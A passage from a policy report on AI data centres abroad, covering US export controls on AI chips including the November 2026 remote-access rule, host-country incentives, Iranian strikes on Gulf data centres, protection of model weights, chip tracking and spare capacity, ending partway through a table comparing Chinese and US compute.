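The gigafactories will probably also depend on American chips, because Europe makes no comparable ones. Humain's deals with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm protect it if one company runs short, but all three need the US government's permission to export. The only large alternative is Chinese, and a host that bought many Huawei chips would risk losing access to American ones.

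### Tax holidays or faster permits

Host governments also compete by offering financial incentives. In February 2026, India announced that foreign companies selling cloud services worldwide from Indian data centres would pay no Indian tax on that income until 2047. They must serve Indian customers through a local reseller, which does pay tax.

In the Carnegie model, opening a 100 MW site a year sooner is worth about $550 million. To gain as much from the tax holiday, a company would have to save $48 million in tax every year for twenty years, at a 6% discount rate. India taxes foreign companies' profits at 35%, so the company would need a taxable profit of $137 million a year, or about 6% of the site's revenue in its first full year. A profitable site could easily make more than that. But if Indian permits took three years longer than a rival country's, the site would need a profit of about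 $400 million a year for the tax holiday to make up for the delay.

The tax holiday may save companies less than it appears to, because they could often argue that their foreign cloud income wasn't taxable in India anyway. In that case the holiday mainly gives them certainty. Because its end date is fixed, a site that opens in 2027 gets twenty years of relief, while one that opens in 2033 gets fourteen.

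The tax holiday means India's treasury gives up revenue, some of which the United States may collect instead when it taxes its companies' foreign income. Faster permits cost the treasury very little, but they can harm local people if officials skip consultation to save time. A host would therefore do better to speed up grid studies and routine approvals than to shorten the time for objections.

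## Getting export licences for the chips

A supplier can have a finished building, a power connection and an agreement with the host government and still need Washington's permission to deliver the chips. It has to answer four questions:

1. Does the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control the chip?
2. Which country is the chip going to?
3. Where is the buyer's parent company based?
4. Who will use the chip over a network?

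If BIS controls the chip, an unfavourable answer to any one of the other questions means the export needs a licence. The answers changed for many buyers on 19 November 2026, when BIS's rule on remote access took effect.

### Which chips BIS controls

BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). A chip that scores 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, 3A090.a. A chip with a lower score can also fall into it if it has enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, and any chip a developer would now choose for a large AI data centre is far above the threshold. A related category, 4A090, covers servers that contain such chips.

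Chip factories may not know what a customer's design is for, so BIS makes them presume that an advanced logic chip from a designer it hasn't approved is a controlled AI chip, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removed some ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS aimed the change at designers in places that AI chips need a licence to reach, which now include Singapore and Malaysia as well as China. A Singaporean start-up may therefore find it harder to get even an ordinary processor made.

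### Why US law covers chips made in Taiwan

American export law applies to goods that leave the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also applies to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but its fabs use American machines and Nvidia's engineers use American design software, so the chips legally count as a direct product of American technology. If a Taiwanese company assembles them into a server and ships it to Malaysia, the shipment needs a US licence even though the server has never been in the United States.

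The United States used this power in October 2023 against two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries needed a BIS licence to deliver chips they made for these companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A licence requirement like this lets the US government block a sale between a Taiwanese manufacturer and a Chinese customer.

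China condemns this as "long-arm jurisdiction". Foreign companies comply mainly because a fab that lost American machines, parts and engineers would soon struggle. Each use of the power gives them another reason to look for equipment without American technology, but nothing can fully replace that technology for advanced chips yet. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule kept the power's worldwide scope for AI chips.

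### Where the chips are going

AI chips need a licence if they are going to most countries in BIS country groups D:1 (national security concerns) and D:4 (missile technology concerns), or to group D:5, the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

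In those five countries, a buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need a licence, but its supplier has to report the shipment. Most European countries, Japan, Australia and India are not on the list. India and Poland have gained the most, since the Diffusion Rule would have capped their chip imports. Singapore also faced a cap under that rule, but BIS never enforced it, and a licence requirement now applies there instead.

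The November rule also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, several exemptions from it and a separate control on model weights. That control would have required companies to get a licence to send the weights of their most advanced closed models to many countries. An American company can now move such a model to a data centre abroad more easily, so protecting the weights depends more on the company's own security.

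### Where the buyer's parent company is based

Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country such as China, wherever the company itself is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt therefore needs a licence for chips that a German company could buy without one.

The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, some exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did. The guidance also let legitimate data centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had, until further notice.

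A supplier has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, which is difficult when the buyer is a new company with private shareholders. BIS also expects suppliers to check for indirect ownership and control.

### Who will use the chips remotely

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one, because BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows this position. Renting is still not an export in itself, but BIS now requires a licence to deliver chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or owned from there.

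This control applies worldwide, covering sites in Sweden as well as Malaysia. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. An operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a licence before it goes over the limit. The control also covers American companies, including those that don't need a licence to send chips to Singapore.

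US export law often doesn't apply to foreign products with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster reports that this control has no such exception. A European server containing a controlled American chip is covered even if the chip is a small part of the server's value.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a shop or social network shows its users, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption spares Chinese retailers and social media companies, but the same chips could be used to train a language model at other times. An operator relying on the exemption would need records of what its customers run as well as who they are.

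### How many chips reach the limit

The limit is 12,000,000 TPP. In H100s, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Each H100 needs about 1.3 kW, including its share of server and cooling power, so 760 of them draw roughly 1 MW. The H200 has the same peak computing speed and gives the same result. BIS named it in January 2026 as an example of a chip below 21,000 TPP that it would consider licensing for China case by case.

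It takes far fewer newer chips to reach the limit. BIS uses the highest score a chip achieves at any bit length. Nvidia's Rubin performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training and 50,000 trillion in inference, which gives 140,000 to 200,000 TPP.

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach the limit | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 1 MW |
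| GB200 (each GPU) | 40,000 | 300, or about four racks | 0.5 MW |
| Rubin | 140,000–200,000 | 60–86, or about one rack | 0.15–0.2 MW |

A limit of roughly one Rubin rack is low for a control meant to stop the training of advanced models. A customer renting H100s at $2.40 an hour each would reach it with about 760 chips, spending about $16 million a year. Running at 40% of their 16-bit peak, those chips would need about two years to match the computation that Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-4, a model from 2023. The rule therefore covers many customers who couldn't train a leading model on what they rent. As chips improve, the limit will cover smaller and smaller sites unless BIS raises it.

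The limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, which share work and copy data as a single system. Otherwise, an operator could avoid the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's cluster between several buildings. A customer could still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites, which would be poorly suited to training one large model but adequate for inference. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the research firm's forecast that Chinese companies may train models at home and run inference abroad.

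It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Morrison Foerster describe the limit as applying to computing power for such "companies", while Wiley refer to "an entity". Until BIS clarifies this, an operator would be safer adding together the computing power for all of them. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting to BIS on both the limit and how computing power is added up.

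### The questions applied to six shipments

The examples assume that the chips are H100s and that nothing else about the buyer raises concern.

| Shipment | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| British cloud company, site in Britain, British customers | No | No restriction on the country, parent or users |
| Singaporean cloud company, site in Singapore | Yes | Country |
| American cloud company, site in Singapore, local customers | No, but the supplier must report it | Exemption for American companies |
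| Chinese company's subsidiary, site in Germany | Yes | Parent |
| French company, site in Sweden, 1,000 chips rented to a Chinese AI company | Yes | Remote use: 15.8 million TPP |
| The same French company, 500 chips rented to the Chinese company | No, unless linked sites take the total over the limit | Remote use: 7.9 million TPP |

### Deadlines and the time a licence takes

BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. The main dates are:

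- **19 November 2026:** the rule takes effect.
- **21 December 2026:** qualifying shipments that were already on their way must arrive by this date.
- **19 January 2027:** public comments close.
- **17 February 2027:** data centres that were already providing Chinese-owned companies with computing power above the limit must have a licence to continue, or risk being cut off from future chips.

The last deadline is tight because operators have 90 days to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Under a 1995 executive order, the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments can take up to 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, and they can pause that period to ask for more information. Some operators will probably have to suspend services while they wait.

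BIS will judge these applications case by case, whereas it usually refuses applications to sell the most powerful chips to Chinese companies. This could allow a Chinese carmaker to rent chips in Europe, for example, but it gives an operator little idea whether its application will succeed.

Waiting for a licence costs money even if it is eventually granted. By Carnegie's figures, a three-month delay to a whole 100 MW site reduces its value by about $145 million, and by more if the owner has already paid for the chips. Developers should therefore apply while the building is under construction. Licences normally last four years, about as long as an owner keeps a generation of chips, so a long-lived site will need new approval for replacement chips.

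The rule's origin adds to the uncertainty, because the officials who must interpret it did not draft it. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. Morrison Foerster also consider some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable", so operators may face disputes over past business.

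### Easier routes for trusted buyers

"Validated end-user" status spares a large operator from applying for a licence each time it buys chips. BIS examines the buyer once, then allows suppliers to ship to it under a general authorisation. BIS created the scheme in 2007 for companies in China, later extended it to India, and opened it to data centres in October 2024. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes the trade-off as strict physical security and cybersecurity requirements at the start in return for fewer individual licences.

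To pass the review, operators may have to give BIS details of their customers, their security measures and how they follow the rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The host government also has to give the United States assurances about the technology. A company with excellent security can therefore still fail if the host government won't cooperate, which gives host governments some influence over which operators succeed.

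The Diffusion Rule revised the scheme in January 2025 and set security duties that were to begin a year later (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). BIS has since rescinded most of that rule, so applicants should ask BIS which conditions still apply before spending months on an application.

When the scheme began, critics complained that some of the first approved Chinese companies had military ties. A data centre operator could also build a site that depends on its approved status and then lose that status. Samsung and SK hynix had it for their Chinese factories until the United States withdrew it at the end of 2025 and moved them to yearly approvals.

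President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips and servers, data systems, models, security and applications for particular countries. The Commerce Department works with other agencies to choose among the proposals, and the winners can get diplomatic support and help with federal loans and guarantees.

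The programme doesn't replace a licence, because the order requires every package to comply with export controls. It may make approval easier, since several of the departments that review licence applications will already have examined the project.

A host country will find a package simpler to buy than separate parts, but the package ties it to American suppliers at every level. It may not suit a government that wants to use American chips with its own language model or a French one. Small companies may also struggle to join a group that can offer the whole package.

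There is little public evidence that many chips have moved through either route. The 2025 approval of 35,000 chips for Humain, a Saudi company, was a licence, so the safest assumption for a developer planning a site is still that it will have to apply for a licence in the ordinary way.

### Singapore: a partner that needs licences

BIS's press release about the new rule is dated 15 November 2026, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

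The United States required licences there because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips would be diverted. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, is under investigation over Nvidia chips that may have gone to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It said it was discussing the details with American officials and asking companies how the rule would affect them. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said Singapore would try to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and that there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington (Ng 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

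Ng reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. The ministry was especially unhappy about a case involving Super Micro, an American server supplier with an office in Singapore. The case weakens the argument for treating companies differently based on where they are headquartered, since American companies' sales need checking too.

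The other Southeast Asian governments were also cautious. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country was prepared and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was asking its industry about the effects, and Malaysia was checking whether imported chips had been re-exported. Experts cited in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) feared damage to the region's reputation and its AI plans, but the article also presents the rule as a chance to tighten supervision.

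Governments would have more reason to tighten supervision if doing so could get them off the list. BIS has threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, but a government also needs to know what would earn an exemption, such as a certain number of inspections or customs records shared with Washington. The UAE received a better export status in July, four months before Singapore's position got worse, although both had joined Pax Silica. Singapore could reasonably conclude that a separate deal with Washington is more useful than membership.

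The first estimate of lost business comes from SemiAnalysis. According to AIAIAI.FYI, by 5 December it was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. At the rents in the Carnegie model, that is about a year's revenue from 500 MW of data centres. The figure covers more than Singapore and includes delayed contracts that may resume once BIS grants a licence. Some of the business must be with Chinese companies that the rule was meant to stop, so only the part from other customers is a cost to friendly countries.

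## Protecting the site, the models and the chips

Once licensed chips reach the host country, the operator has to protect the site, the model weights stored there and the chips. A drone can wreck the building, and a spy can copy the weights without anyone noticing. Unauthorised users can also get access to the chips through resale or by renting them under a false name.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

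On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from fire-fighting caused further damage.

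AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centres that back each other up. This protects customers from a fire or a power cut at one site. The zones in a region are all within 100 km of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). But the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so even customers who had spread their systems across zones lost service.

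Three large Emirati banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing and food delivery app Careem went down (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). AWS told customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, but data residency laws prevented some banks, hospitals and government agencies from doing so.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept getting longer. On the first day, it expected to reconnect the first zone within several hours, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department had shut off both the mains and the backup generators. By the end of April, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several months (Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026)).

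The Bahrain region went completely offline in April, when a second zone failed. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. By then AWS had moved its customers elsewhere, so the new attack did not seem to affect its services.

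On 15 September, AWS said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone to be hit. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had already moved. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Iran has since threatened other sites. In April, its armed forces published a video with a map of Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, threatened data centres across the region in an interview on state television (PressTV's *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026)). In late November he said such attacks could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026).

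That prediction is far-fetched. Stephen notes in *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* that the Gulf states have shown they can intercept attacks and that the American AI industry does not depend only on the Middle East. But a threat can deter tenants even if Iran never carries it out. In September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, where it was expected to take a fifth of the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may be only one reason OpenAI had not signed.

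### What hardening and air defence can do

The UAE is rethinking the campus because of the war. Sources told Reuters that the later phases would probably be spread across the country, with some buildings underground and those holding the most sensitive data inside mountains (The Straits Times). Officials are also considering blast-resistant concrete, missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, and backup power and cooling. G42, which is building the campus, said work was going as planned.

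Thick concrete can protect servers from fragments and small drones. Transformers and cooling equipment are much harder to protect, and Brookings lists them among the parts whose loss can take a large cluster offline. Large transformers stand outdoors and usually contain flammable oil. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a 100 MW site has to release about 100 MW of heat into the air or water outside. Even an underground data centre therefore needs cooling equipment on the surface, and its servers would have to shut down within minutes if that equipment failed. Attackers can easily find the equipment in satellite images.

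Operators can put blast walls between transformers and divide the cooling among separate plants. They should also store spare transformers off site, because a new one can take years to arrive.

Air defence can stop most drones and still fail to protect a site. If each drone has the same independent chance of being stopped, then:

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − (chance of stopping each drone)^(number of drones)

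A defence with a 90% chance of stopping each drone has an 88% chance of letting through at least one in an attack by 20. If the chance of stopping each drone rises to 99%, there is still an 18% chance that at least one gets through. An attack drone may cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so the defender can run out of money or missiles first. Brookings warns that hardening and air defence may not be reliable against long campaigns by swarms of cheap drones, or against attacks on the power supply outside the site.

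The host country's armed forces usually provide air defence, and every interceptor they assign to a data centre is unavailable to protect homes and water plants. Hosts also have reason to ask what a site is used for. Iranian state media claimed that Iran attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Keeping military work at separate sites would weaken this justification for attacking the other sites, though it would not stop Iran from attacking them.

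### Why model weights need more than ordinary cloud security

Ordinary cloud security is good at blocking outsiders and keeping customers away from each other's data, but it relies on trusting the company that runs the machines, including its administrators and the technicians with physical access to them. Encryption protects files in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt a model's weights to use them. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, and the developer can't take that copy back.

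Putting the weights abroad adds to these risks because a foreign intelligence service may find it easier to recruit local staff, and the developer has to consider the host government's legal powers.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known scale for this problem in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level describes the kind of attacker that a system could probably stop, although at level 5 RAND claims only that the defence could plausibly work.

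| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | $10 million and a year |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion and several years |

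A country that wanted a rival's best model would probably make stealing it a priority, so the newest weights need at least security level 4 and preferably level 5. RAND thought level 5 would take years to reach and require help from national security agencies. Level 3 may be enough for an older model.

Allied sites don't have to meet a common security level. The detailed security terms of Humain's chip licence and of G42's agreement with Microsoft are mostly secret. EU law requires data centre operators to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to protect their model weights against insiders and non-state attackers, which is roughly level 3.

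The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has recommended stricter terms for sites that receive American export packages. In high-risk countries, it would require operators to meet FedRAMP High, the US standard for cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data. This would be a good minimum, but meeting a list of controls doesn't prove that a site could stop an attack by a determined state.

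There is even less public evidence about how secure allied sites are, and no published assessment seems to place any of them on RAND's scale. Even leading developers have admitted to security gaps at home. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it said the measures were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. A government should therefore treat an unverified site as level 2 or 3 until an independent team has tried to break in.

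One defence is confidential computing, a hardware feature that protects data even while a chip is processing it. It can also reassure the host country, because it shields local customers' data from the American operator. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips might not be secure against a well-funded state, which could physically tamper with them.

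Operators can also limit how fast data leaves the site. Suppose a server rack sends out only text and can manage with 2 megabits per second. Copying one terabyte of weights through that connection would take:

8,000,000 megabits ÷ 2 megabits per second = 4,000,000 seconds, or 46 days

A thief who controlled 100 racks could take a different part of the model from each and finish in about 11 hours, so the operator also has to watch the total across all racks. The limit would be less useful for a model that produces video, because video needs a much faster connection.

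### Keeping track of the chips

Some chips are much easier to steal than others. Brookings notes that a smuggler can carry Nvidia's H100s, which are separate units, more easily than the huge single-wafer processor made by the American company Cerebras. But a customer can misuse chips of any size over a network, so operators have to track both the hardware and the people who use it.

| Method | What it shows | How someone could get around it |
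|---|---|---|
| Inventory of serial numbers | Which chips the operator says it has | Falsify the records |
| Inspection | Which chips are there that day | Remove them after the visit |
| Customer checks | Who is renting the chips | Hide behind a shell company |
| Location verification | Roughly where a chip is between visits | Copy its secret key |

IFP recommends that operators receiving American export packages keep records of every chip, report any sale and give BIS the right to inspect the site. Inspectors don't need to check everything. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

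1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

If only 1% of the chips are missing, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for the same confidence. The operator must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start inspections and install security cameras immediately, without waiting for new technology. Host governments may object to American officials entering their data centres, so joint inspections would be easier for them to accept.

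Customer checks should establish who owns a renter, who is paying and whether the computing it uses fits its stated business. These checks have mattered more since BIS began requiring licences for some chips that Chinese companies use remotely. IFP argues that American cloud operators can make them better than the US government can once chips have been sold outright, because operators can see basic patterns of use and cut off a customer. The argument is reasonable, but those same abilities are why host countries worry about American operators.

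Location verification uses the time a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. The speed of light in optical fibre then limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = reply time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be no more than 400 km away by fibre. Even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 600 km, and the nearest part of China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, because the network may be busy. This check would also be less useful in Taiwan, which is much closer to the Chinese coast.

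The main weakness of location checks is the secret key that identifies each chip. Scher and Thiergart explain that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for instance by having a machine in Singapore respond for a chip in China. Chips therefore need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on location checks alone.

No US law requires location verification yet. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three possible methods in the draft: inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves. In November the bill was one of three chip measures Congress might add to its annual defence bill, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely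 To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Congress was still considering legislation on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The industry questions whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

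Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers choose whether to install the software, so it helps honest operators prove where their chips are but does little to catch smugglers.

China objects to chip tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American tracking proposals. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Friendly governments may share these worries about a system that lets the US government see where all their AI chips are. They would have more reason to accept a system that reported only a chip's general area and could not switch the chip off.

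### How much spare capacity to build

Since no defence is certain, an operator that has to keep serving customers needs spare capacity at other sites. Suppose customers need 300 MW of computing and the operator wants to be able to lose any one of its *n* equal sites. The remaining sites must supply the full 300 MW, so:

size of each site = 300 ÷ (*n* − 1)

The last column uses Colossus 2's cost of about $38 million per MW.

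| Number of sites | Size of each | Total capacity | Spare capacity | Cost of the spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 MW | 600 MW | 300 MW | $11.4 billion |
| 3 | 150 MW | 450 MW | 150 MW | $5.7 billion |
| 4 | 100 MW | 400 MW | 100 MW | $3.8 billion |
| 6 | 60 MW | 360 MW | 60 MW | $2.3 billion |

Going from two sites to four saves $7.6 billion, but going from four to six saves only another $1.5 billion. Each extra site also needs its own grid connection and guards, and holds another copy of the weights that someone could steal, so four is a reasonable choice in this example. The operator can use the spare chips for research or training that can stop in an emergency.

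The calculation assumes that only one site fails at a time. If each of four sites has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing two or more is about 0.2%. If the four sites are instead in one region, with a 5% chance each year of a war that closes them all, the chance of a shortage is at least 5%, more than twenty times as high. Such a war would also remove the 100 MW of spare capacity.

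Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus across the UAE would limit the damage from a single strike, but Iran could still reach every site. In March, drones damaged data centres in two countries on the same day. However much capacity the operator in this example has in the Gulf, it needs 300 MW elsewhere to keep serving its customers through a war. If two of its four 100 MW sites are in the Gulf, a war would leave it with only 200 MW.

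Customers also need copies of their data outside the war zone, but data residency laws may forbid this. Christian expects governments may eventually have to change those laws to allow foreign backups. A host could do this before a crisis by approving encrypted copies in a named allied country and keeping the keys itself. It would have to accept that a foreign court or government might block access to the copies.

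## Choosing between friendshoring and export controls

Guards, inspections and spare capacity make every foreign site more expensive, so a government should ask what friendshoring gives it that export controls don't. Export controls limit how much compute a rival can get, while friendshoring changes where friendly countries make and run their own compute. BIS licenses the chips in both cases, but the two policies cost different people money, take effect at different speeds and fail in different ways.

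| | Export controls | Friendshoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | How much compute a rival has | Where friendly countries' chip factories and data centres are |
| Who pays | Chip and equipment makers that lose sales, including allied ones | Taxpayers, chip buyers, investors and people living near the sites |
| How soon it acts | At once for new sales, but chips already delivered keep working | About two years for a data centre, three or more for a chip factory |
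| How long the advantage lasts | Until the rival can make comparable chips | About four years for a set of chips, decades for a factory or power supply |
| What it asks of allies | To give up sales to China and police re-exports | To provide land, power, money and security |
| How others evade it | Smuggling, shell companies, renting chips abroad | Hosts admit forbidden users, or sign agreements and don't enforce them |
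| How easily a government can reverse it | By changing one regulation | Slowly, though a host can shut a site down quickly |

Export controls look cheap because most of their cost doesn't appear in a government budget. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington restricted sales of one of its chips to China in April 2025. South Korean memory makers have also lost Chinese business because of a US rule. Friendshoring's cost is more visible because it includes grants and tax credits, and its benefits take years to arrive.

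### US controls on China since 2022

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The main limit covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and H800, modified processors with slower connections. In October 2023, BIS began restricting chips that calculated fast, regardless of how fast they exchanged data. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates slowly but is good at inference because it has fast memory. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

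The Trump administration has also used the controls in bargaining. It restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and agreed that July to let them resume. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the United States had to allow the sales again to get China to restart shipments of key materials. In effect, China used its control of minerals to regain some access to chips.

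The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences to send the Nvidia H200 and similar chips to China. It now considers them case by case, under several conditions:

- The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and that the sale will not use factory capacity needed for them.
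- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer must check who its own customers are, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

If American customers had bought two million H200s, China could buy up to one million, which would have almost the capacity that Colossus 2 had in September. Because of the testing condition, chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States first, where they may be subject to the 25% chip tariff.

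The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany or Malaysia. A Chinese cloud company might therefore get H200s for Shanghai but not for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, where it would compete with American companies for customers.

In November 2026, BIS tightened the controls again by requiring licences for some of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes this as the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia centred on its Singaporean customer Megaspeed. The change came within eleven months of the United States making it easier for Chinese companies to buy some chips.

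### What the controls have done to China's compute

China has enough data centre buildings but too few chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 GW of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026. That is over 40% of US capacity, but China's AI compute was only about a fifth of the US total in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

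Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put China's output of AI chips at 1–4% of America's in 2025 and expect only 1–2% in 2026. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about 4% as much total compute as Nvidia.

Memory is one of Huawei's main constraints. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia should also get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte of memory:

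11 × 9 ≈ 99

Huawei's domestic memory would therefore support about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would have enough memory for about 11%. The 1% comes from a projection about memory, so comparing it with Somala and Bye's 4% doesn't show a trend.

The effect is visible at Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate from satellite images and public sources that it has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the details, which show that China also pays more for its compute:

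| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1.1 million |
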